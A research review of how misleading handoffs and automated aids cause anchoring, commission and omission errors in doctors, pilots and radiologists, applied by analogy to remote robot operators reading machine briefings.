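Experienced doctors seem more willing to challenge a wrong diagnosis. In *The effects of rudeness, experience, and perspective-taking on challenging premature closure* (2021), Avesar, Erez and colleagues ran 41 simulations with doctors from a children's intensive care unit. Each began with a handoff that gave a wrong diagnosis, either neutrally or rudely. Only 31 percent of residents challenged it, compared with 86 percent of fellows, who are further along in their training, and 82 percent of fully trained attending physicians.

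After a neutral handoff, 71 percent of doctors challenged the wrong diagnosis, compared with 55 percent after a rude one. Among residents, the figures were 50 and 12.5 percent. Both differences could be due to chance, and there were only 16 residents in the comparison. Because every doctor received a wrong diagnosis, the trial can be used to compare who challenged it but not to measure how much harm it did.

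Experience does not always help. In Meyer's study, physicians who gave the right diagnosis had not been in practice reliably longer than those who gave the wrong one. Popovich and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy*, gave senior and more junior hospital doctors one of two versions of a written case. Both contained the same facts, but one emphasised those that suggest a pulmonary embolism. All the doctors who read that version considered an embolism, compared with half of those who read the other, and seniority made no difference.

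Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, repeated the test with 39 American emergency physicians, most of them fully trained. The version that pointed towards an embolism put familiar cues such as recent surgery and "hemoptysis" first. The other scattered the same findings through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". The version physicians read again affected whether they listed an embolism among their three leading diagnoses. A 62-second time limit had no clear effect on this. A second case, about a different lung disease, gave no usable result because only 9 percent of physicians thought of that disease in either version.

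Removing the named cause from a briefing does not make it neutral. "Arm stopped with box at shelf lip" contains only observations, but it would still make most readers think of a snag. Neither version of the embolism case named a diagnosis, yet the suggestive wording in these experiments made doctors more likely to consider the serious illness it pointed towards. Such wording does harm when it points away from the real problem.

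### Heart failure on the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for a similar effect with real patients in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*. They examined records of 108,019 emergency visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. The breathlessness could come from the heart failure or from another cause, such as a pulmonary embolism. Before a doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. This note mentioned heart failure in 4.1 percent of visits.

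Every patient had heart failure, so the note was true whenever it mentioned the condition. It could mislead only by implying that heart failure was causing the breathlessness. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8 percent of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4 percent when it did not. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors who tested for an embolism did so about 15 minutes later, and doctors were more likely to order a blood test for worsening heart failure (78 percent against 71).

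Doctors diagnosed emboli less often during the emergency department visit when the note mentioned heart failure, but not less often over the following month. The rates during the visit were 0.08 percent with heart failure on the note and 0.23 percent without it. Within 30 days, they were 1.2 and 1.1 percent, which is not a reliable difference. In the raw counts, doctors found 2 of 43 emboli during the visit when the note mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 when it did not. That suggests delay, though it is based on very few patients whose notes mentioned heart failure. Some of the later emboli may also have formed after the visit, and the records cannot include emboli that were never diagnosed. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

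Records like these can show that doctors acted differently when the note named heart failure, but they cannot prove that the note was the reason. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had been in hospital for it more often than the others, and fewer of them had chronic lung disease or a racing heart. Ly and colleagues adjusted for such differences and compared visits handled by the same doctor. The similar 30-day rates also count against the idea that doctors tested these patients less because they were at lower risk. But a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tells the doctor too, and that could have influenced the doctor even if the note had been blank.

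### Experiments that found no bias

The most direct contrary result comes from *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025), in which 34 South African doctors took over a simulated patient under anaesthesia. A plug of mucus then blocked the breathing tube. Half the doctors had read a handover that described the patient as previously healthy, and half had read that he had poorly controlled asthma, which could suggest an airway spasm instead. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups.

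However, 240 seconds was also the maximum, because the simulation ended then. At least half of each group had run out of time, so the measure could hardly have detected a delay. Only 13 of the 34 doctors removed the blocked tube, which would have saved the patient. Nine of the 17 doctors who read about asthma considered the right diagnosis, compared with 12 of 17 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment is weak evidence that a misleading handover is harmless, but it does show that doctors can fixate without one, because eight who had read that the patient was healthy still settled on an airway spasm.

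Bondevik and Frotvedt (2018), in *Biased Thinking in the Face of Uncertainty*, tested 128 Norwegian medical students across two experiments. The students read about psychiatric patients, with the order of symptoms varied, and made a preliminary diagnosis. They then chose and interpreted further information. Bondevik and Frotvedt found no sign that students fixed on the early symptoms, favoured information that supported their first diagnosis, or became overconfident. The review *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (2025) describes a survey of 73 surgeons in which adding a detail designed to cause anchoring did not significantly change their decisions.

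These results are a good reason to doubt that anchoring and confirmation bias affect every diagnosis. They conflict less with Meyer's trial than they seem to, because nobody gave the Norwegian students a diagnosis. A student may be willing to revise their own first guess but still defer to a family doctor, who presumably had a reason for the opinion.

### Knowledge against extra thinking time

Doctors who resist a misleading cue may know more about the findings that distinguish a disease from similar ones. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility to anchoring bias*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) tested how well 68 Dutch residents knew such findings for six diseases. A week later the residents diagnosed six cases, three of which contained a misleading detail near the beginning. Residents who knew more of the findings fell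 for the misleading detail less often than those who knew fewer, but the two groups performed similarly on cases without one.

Both groups took longer and felt less confident, to a similar degree, when the misleading detail was present, so extra deliberation does not explain why one group did better. The misleading detail was part of the case, not a colleague's opinion, and Mamede and colleagues measured the residents' knowledge without changing it. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence that knowledge itself protects physicians. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, they trained some physicians in the findings that separate similar diseases. Untrained physicians did worse on cases set up to trigger availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, while trained physicians did equally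 well with and without the trigger.

Meyer, by contrast, found that students' knowledge of heart attacks did not protect them, but differences between the studies may explain the conflicting results. Meyer's questionnaire asked for typical symptoms, while Mamede's test covered the differences between similar diseases. Mamede's residents also had the evidence in front of them, whereas Meyer's students had to ask for it. Knowledge may help people interpret a telling fact without making them look for it. If so, an operator would need to learn that motor temperature separates an overheated arm from a caught box, and would also need the temperature on the screen.

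### From the ward to the control room

Most of the participants in these experiments were students, interns or residents. When an experiment also included more experienced doctors, they usually did better, so Meyer's 27 percent figure for students is a poor guide to how an operator who has done thousands of takeovers would perform. It may be a fairer guide for someone in their first weeks on the job.

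The researchers also selected cases that were easy to get wrong. A heart attack and a pulmonary embolism can both cause chest pain and breathlessness, and each written case was designed to have a plausible alternative diagnosis. An operator would probably reject an implausible briefing, such as one that blamed a shelf when the robot was standing in an empty corridor.

Wrong diagnoses were far more common in the experiments than would be acceptable in a working system. They made up half of the suggestions in the Japanese handoffs and in both of Staal's experiments, and all of them in Avesar's. In the Swiss hospital records, 15 percent of patients had a diagnostic error of any kind during their stay, but this is only a rough comparison because many of those errors did not come from a handover. The experiments can therefore be used to estimate what happens when a diagnosis is wrong, but not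 how often operators would make mistakes overall. Repeated bad suggestions may also make people suspicious, so operators whose system is nearly always right could be more trusting than these doctors were.

Martínez and Martínez note that written cases lack the interruptions, fatigue and competing patients that make doctors rely on mental shortcuts, and may therefore underestimate bias. Written cases also lack colleagues and a patient who can respond, any of whom might interrupt a mistaken line of thought. A remote operator also faces interruptions, and often has nobody on site to ask.

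Nearly all of these experiments measured whether doctors found the right cause of a patient's symptoms. None tested whether a doctor with the right diagnosis missed a separate danger, as in the bystander version of the warehouse case. Meyer's students asked a median of five questions when they heard the correct diagnosis and seven when they heard none. The shorter interview did no harm, but the mannequin had only one problem, so there was no second one to miss.

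## Do people follow a wrong diagnosis from a machine?

People often follow a wrong diagnosis from a machine, sometimes after opening the readings that contradict it. In one simulated control room, 18 of 42 participants accepted the first wrong diagnosis their automated aid gave, while 13 of 14 people working without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Most participants in experiments on this question have been engineering students or doctors, so the results apply to robot operators only by analogy.

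Researchers use the term automation bias for relying on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to two types of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. In the motor version of the warehouse case, this would mean believing "Box caught on shelf lip" and ordering another lift when the motor has overheated. An omission error is missing a problem, such as the person kneeling behind the robot, because the system did not report it. The experiments described here concern commission errors.

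### An aid that was right eighteen times

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm went off, and the participant had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Participants could check tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, but they had to click on each one to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

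Fourteen participants worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault as soon as the alarm sounded. For some, the aid gave only a diagnosis, for others it also listed actions to take, and for the rest it also carried out the repair once they approved it. The experimenters told all 42 that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong.

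Forty-three percent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50 percent when it also recommended actions, and 36 percent when it carried out the repair automatically. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so recommending an action did not clearly make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. Other experiments suggest that it can. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft performed worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended a response.

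### Three ways to accept a wrong diagnosis

Of the 18 participants who made the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and then ordered the wrong repair anyway. The other seven had skipped at least one necessary check.

Participants who caught the aid's error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. Staal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in residents' eye movements. In both studies, though, noticing the conflict may have caused the longer look, rather than the reverse.

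Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what such people had taken in. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the participant had checked and what they had shown. Eleven participants had accepted the diagnosis, in three different ways:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
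- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower.
- One reported the contradictory readings correctly and followed the aid regardless, without being able to give a clear reason.

All but four of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis could recall what they had checked. Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". They think confirmation bias is unlikely to explain it, because the participants were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. But three people misremembered a reading in the direction of the diagnosis, which confirmation bias would also produce, and four people are too few to tell whether it was the cause. In a control room, this type of error would be hard to find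 afterwards, because the log would record the operator opening all the right screens.

### Why checking fades, and what one failure changes

Manzey and colleagues draw on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that treats most automation bias as a problem of attention. A person with several tasks moves attention away from whatever seems to be working. If the aid is right, the person has saved effort without harm, which encourages even less checking next time. A failure of the aid encourages more checking.

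The two experiments support only part of this account. In the first, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. They also completed fewer of the necessary checks when a fault was complicated, especially if the aid carried out repairs for them. They tended to skip the extra step of changing something in the system to see how it responded. In the second experiment, however, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept a wrong one. Six of 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 after twenty.

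Seeing the aid fail made a much clearer difference. In the second experiment, the aid gave half the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these 44 people, 2 (4.5 percent) accepted the wrong diagnosis it gave at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 (20 percent) who had not seen it fail before. The first group's trust in the aid partly recovered as it went on working, but they continued to check more thoroughly, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings compared with 92 percent in the other group.

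Both groups received the same training, so the difference came from experiencing a failure. This is a good reason to include wrong briefings in the training of remote operators. But the whole session lasted about two hours at most, which is too short to test whether the effect would last through months of correct briefings.

### How much weight experts give to an AI's estimate

A numerical estimate can show whether a machine partly influenced someone, whereas a person usually either accepts a machine's diagnosis or doesn't. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants did this first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

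Rosbach and colleagues then modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. A weight of 0.41 for the AI means that if the AI's estimate had been 10 points higher, the expert's final estimate would have been about 4 points higher.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
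| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The experts gave the AI's estimates almost as much weight as their own, and the countdown brought the two weights closer together. Röseler and colleagues did not find that hurrying had this effect, but their participants saw answers supposedly from a fellow participant, not from a useful AI. The experts' own estimates became less accurate under the countdown, so it was reasonable for them to rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues describe the AI's influence as anchoring, but a sensible person would give roughly half the weight to an independent adviser of similar quality. Stronger evidence of bias is that the AI's estimate still influenced the experts, though less strongly, when following it made them less accurate.

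Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI moved an expert's estimate across that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (7 percent), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the AI corrected an expert's mistake. The AI reduced the average error but caused slightly more wrong decisions at the threshold than it prevented. The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without it.

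The 7 percent figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often people followed a wrong estimate. But it may also overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts would probably have changed sides after two weeks anyway.

### Deliberate errors from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial that tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted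 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole gap arose in the cases with flawed advice, it would be about twice as large there.

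The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be help that one group missed rather than harm from the errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) makes that comparison in another group of clinicians. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 63 percent of the time alone and 53 percent with the AI's output. Their rate of false positives, or diagnoses of a condition that was not there, also rose from 28 to 44 percent.

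Experience gives some protection against following a machine's wrong diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

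### Does the same advice carry more weight from a machine?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared a machine's influence with a colleague's by changing only the apparent source of the advice. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

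Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI; the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. Asking operators whether they trust their system may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will follow it. Individuals varied widely. Among radiologists, 28 percent got both cases that came with wrong advice wrong, and 28 percent got both right. Among the other doctors, the shares were 42 and 17 percent.

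A later experiment with the same materials had a different result. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. All the advice was correct, so the result suggests that doctors followed advice more readily when it had the AI label, but it does not show that they would do the same with wrong advice.

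Wider research on whether people follow advice from algorithms is mixed. According to an essay covered by Medical Economics, people distrust and override algorithms in roughly 75 percent of studies, even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. But Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that people typically move about 30 percent of the way towards another person's advice and around 45 to 54 percent of the way towards an algorithm's. The figures for human and algorithmic advice come from different tasks, so the gap between them may have little to do with the source. There is no good basis for assuming that an operator will trust "Box caught on shelf lip" more, or less, because a machine wrote it.

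### Fluent explanations and nobody to question

Changing the label tests only the effect of what people believe about the source. A machine's briefing may also differ from a colleague's in how it is written and whether the reader can ask questions about it.

A language model can write a polished justification for a wrong diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a language model's explanations on 623 members of the public, who had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. When the AI was right, its answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and the answer with an explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the answer alone and by 21.1 with an explanation.

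The explanations rarely described signs that were not in the picture. They more often applied real criteria to ambiguous features, such as the mismatched halves of a harmless mole. Such an explanation can look complete because each statement in it is plausible. "Box caught on shelf lip: wrist sensor recorded a jolt, box is within a centimetre of the lip" would look complete in the same way, but both observations could also be true if the motor had overheated.

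The explanations in this experiment added content as well as style, so it can't show the effect of fluent wording alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs, and found that wrong explanations did not mislead them in the same way. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Xu thinks clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while novices use the explanation to form an opinion. The physicians may also have had little accuracy to lose, since their first answer without AI was right only 11.5 percent of the time. Still, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred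 to wrong advice more than the physicians did on the same task, which fits Xu's interpretation. Both groups did worse with a wrong AI suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgement.

An operator who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask "Did you see it catch, or are you guessing?" Gaube and colleagues point out that automated advice usually doesn't allow this kind of exchange. They add that doctors normally ask a colleague for advice after looking at a case themselves, whereas an automated system may give its advice before they have looked. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee family doctors in Germany said that limited access to colleagues made them more likely to accept an AI's suggestions without enough checking. These claims are opinions rather than measured effects. A language model could answer follow-up questions, but this would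 help only if its answers drew on evidence that the original diagnosis didn't use.

### When trusting the aid is sensible

People did better overall by following a usually correct aid in the first life-support experiment. Those with the aid got almost all of the first 18 faults right, while those without it averaged about 91 percent. Over all 19 faults, that comes to about 17.3 correct diagnoses per person without the aid and about 18.6 with it, assuming that everyone who rejected the aid's one wrong diagnosis then found the right one.

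High rates of agreement with a wrong output can also exaggerate the harm, because some people would have been wrong without the machine. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings by pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI but adopted its error. By comparison, 477 readings changed from wrong to right with AI assistance.

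How reliable an aid must be depends on what people gain when it is right and lose when it is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' melanoma task, the version with explanations gained 13.4 points on correct answers and lost 21.1 on wrong ones. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of reliability, the break-even point would be:

21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1) = 0.61

The AI would therefore have to be right more than 61 percent of the time to improve overall accuracy. It was right for 10 of every 12 images, so it helped.

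This calculation treats every error as equally bad, so it is a weaker defence of trusting the aid when a robot is involved. A correct briefing may save the operator half a minute, while a wrong one may damage the robot or injure someone. If a wrong briefing does fifty times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even point rises to 50 ÷ 51, or about 98 percent.

An aid with a good average record can also be unreliable in a particular group of cases. Suppose a robot stops 1,000 times. In 900 stops its sensors are working and its diagnosis is right 95 percent of the time. In the other 100, a sensor has failed and the diagnosis is right only 40 percent of the time. The robot is right in 895 of the 1,000 stops, or nearly 90 percent, yet an operator who follows every briefing will be wrong in most of the stops with a failed sensor. If the operator can't tell the two groups apart, following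 the briefing may still be the best choice. But if the robot's status screen shows a sensor fault, the operator has good reason to stop relying on the average.

The defence is weakest when checking is quick. An operator who can open the motor temperature with one click can test the briefing without starting the diagnosis from scratch. Many of the life-support faults took only two readings to check. The defence also fails if a company counts the operator's approval as an independent safeguard, because an operator who approves whatever the system proposes adds no protection against its mistakes.

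## Do people miss hazards that the system did not report?

People can miss far more problems when a system that usually reports them fails to report one. In one simulated flight task, students missed 41 percent of the events that their automated aid failed to announce, while students with no aid missed 3 percent of the same events. Weaker evidence suggests that pointing someone to one object makes them miss a more dangerous one nearby. Most of these experiments used flight simulators, search tasks or mammograms, so they apply to robot operators only by analogy.

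In the bystander version of the warehouse case, the operator could miss the person behind the robot because the words "Box caught on shelf lip" draw attention to the shelf, and the operator never thinks of the floor behind the robot. Or the operator could think of the floor but decide not to check it, assuming the system would have reported anyone there.

It is sometimes reasonable to treat a briefing that doesn't mention a hazard as evidence that the hazard isn't there. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that someone is behind the robot in 1 of every 50 stops. If a rear sensor detects 95 percent of people and gives no false alarms, a briefing that mentions nobody lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,000. If the robot has no rear sensor, the chance is still 1 in 50. Both briefings would read the same, so an operator can't tell how much the omission means without knowing what the sensors cover.

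### When the aid stays silent

The best-known test of such omission errors is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

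Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. The students knew that it might miss some, and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and those without it missed 0.18. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy as 65 percent, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59 percent.)

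Both groups saw the same six events on the same instruments, so the events were no harder for the students with the aid. These students also didn't think the aid was perfect, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to miss more, which fits the idea that they took silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. But this is a correlation, and students who had missed events may have described the aid that way afterwards.

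Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. But students with the aid did better across all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it. The aid improved responses to the many events it announced but worsened responses to the few it missed, and for a robot operator, one of those missed events could injure someone.

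In a second experiment by Skitka, neither a partner, training nor a prompt to verify reliably changed how many unannounced events people missed. The 144 students did the task alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Learning about the two errors did make people less likely to follow wrong instructions. Each combination of conditions had only eight individuals or pairs, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

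A "Verify" prompt may fail here because it appears only next to an instruction. When the aid misses an event, it gives no instruction, so there is no prompt. A briefing that ends "please confirm the box is caught" has the same weakness, because it sends the operator back to the shelf.

Professionals also make omission errors. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that both novices and experts make omission and commission errors, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested experienced pilots on airline-style automation and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there.

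Omission errors have the most consistent support of the effects covered here. Skitka reports that the result has held up repeatedly, although much of that work comes from one group of collaborators. The main doubt is how well it applies to handover briefings. Skitka's students spent over an hour with an aid that kept announcing events, and may have learned to wait for it. An operator gets no such practice from a single briefing, but might from dozens in a shift.

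### An arrow to the tank and a missed nuclear device

A system can also draw attention away from a hazard by pointing correctly at something else. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people searched hilly landscapes, projected on the walls around them, for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated headset display showed arrows pointing to every tank and half the mines, but to none of the soldiers. On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared near a tank or a soldier. It stood out from the background more than the other targets, and participants had been told to give it priority, but no arrow pointed to it.

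People found the device 72 percent of the time when it was near a soldier and 53 percent of the time when it was near a tank marked by an arrow. The arrows were never wrong, and they helped people find mines much faster. This result is close to the bystander version of the warehouse case.

Two features of the design make the 19-point gap hard to interpret. Every tank had an arrow and no soldier did, so something about the tanks may have contributed. Each trial also ended once the person had reported one object. Someone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no further chance to see the device, whereas someone looking for a soldier searched for longer. The arrow may therefore have caused some of the misses by shortening the search. But the device was always within 15 degrees of the tank or soldier, so the arrow led people almost to it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) describe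 similar failures to notice clearly visible things in driving, medical imaging and laboratory searches.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, tested about 120 students on a desktop screen, with an augmented-reality headset or in virtual reality. In all three experiments, people made more errors on an uncued important target when the display cued a routine target, but the difference was never statistically significant. The combined data are consistent with anything from about one percentage point fewer errors to ten points more. Because the important target appeared on few trials, the experiments can't rule out a moderate effect, but they make one as large as Yeh's look unlikely for this task.

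In two of the three experiments in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), people given accurate cues to common threats were more likely to miss a rare threat that was never cued. Participants played a military lookout game. In the first experiment, each person met the rare threat repeatedly, and accurate cues did not significantly increase misses. In the second, each person met it only once, and those with accurate cues missed it more often than those without cues. The third, in virtual reality, gave a similar result.

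The difference may be due to surprise, since people who have already encountered the rare threat know to look for it. If so, operators who have never found a bystander behind a stopped robot would be affected most. This explanation would also fit Manzey and colleagues' finding that people checked an aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail, although their experiment concerned wrong diagnoses.

### A wrong cue and a missing cue

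People can also make a different error, which is to follow a cue that points to the wrong object. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people looked for a target among 48 objects in a room, either unaided or with one of three headset cues: an arrow, a small map or a picture of the target. For one group, the cue indicated the wrong object on 17 percent of trials. The type of cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people were most likely to follow blindly when it was wrong.

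Someone who follows a wrong arrow looks at the wrong object and has a chance to notice that it doesn't match the target, which a missing cue doesn't give them. The 2023 experiment is therefore evidence about following bad advice, and provides little evidence about hazards that the system leaves out.

### Cancers without a mark

Researchers can study this question in breast screening, where trained professionals look for real disease. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. It can miss a cancer, and the radiologist may then take the unmarked image as reassurance.

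Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 cases with CAD output. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly. Nineteen other readers saw the same cases without CAD. Readers with CAD detected fewer cancers on average, and the gap was largest for cancers that CAD had not marked correctly. Because the two groups took part in separate studies, differences in skill between them could explain part of the gap.

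Cancers that software misses are often hard for people too, so a comparison group is essential for judging whether the software's miss caused the person's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed 32 of them, and the readers had dismissed its correct mark on the other 13. The readers might have missed some of the 32 even without the AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) found that human readers had a median error rate of 63 percent on 13 malignant lesions that an AI had failed to locate.

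People catch some cancers that an AI misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 cancers that either the AI or human screening had missed, but not both. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those people missed. A reader who searched only the areas the AI marked could miss some of the small cancers that the AI misses.

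Marks also help people find things. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026), radiologists who saw an AI's output after writing their own report added lesions of all four types studied. They added calcifications most often, at about 2.4 per 100 breasts. They had already searched the image themselves, so a lack of AI marks could not have shortened that first search.

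A mark can also change how people judge an area they are already looking at. *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* (Barnes, 2008) describes research in which people became more suspicious of marked areas. Readers who were better at telling cancers from harmless features without CAD were less likely to change their answers because of incorrect marks. By the same logic, the absence of a mark might make a faint shadow seem less suspicious, even to someone who looks straight at it.

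### Stopping at the first problem

Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality can make them less likely to report a second. They call this "satisfaction of search", and the emergency doctors' term "search satisfying" comes from it. One possible explanation is that the radiologist feels satisfied and stops looking. Unlike the CAD effect, satisfaction of search can happen without software, after a radiologist's own first finding.

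The effect appeared in early chest X-ray experiments, but its form has since changed. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists read 64 chest images with and without an artificial nodule. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but they were no worse at telling which images had them and spent just as long looking. They seem to have demanded stronger evidence for a second finding rather than searched less completely.

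If robot operators behave the same way, giving them more time may not be enough. An operator who has confirmed that the box is caught might glimpse a dark shape at the edge of a second camera image and dismiss it as a shadow, because the box already explains the stop.

Machine operators can also keep working on the first fault after a second appears. Human-factors researchers call this cognitive lockup, the tendency to deal with problems one at a time even when a later one is more urgent. The 1972 Everglades crash is a standard example.

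In *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (2011), Schreuder and Mioch studied lockup with a computer game in which 46 people fought fires on a ship. While they dealt with an ordinary fire, an urgent one could break out. People were more likely to stay with the first fire if they had nearly finished with it, and less likely to stay the second time they did the task. Time pressure had no effect. An operator who has almost freed the box may therefore be less willing to leave it than one who has just started.

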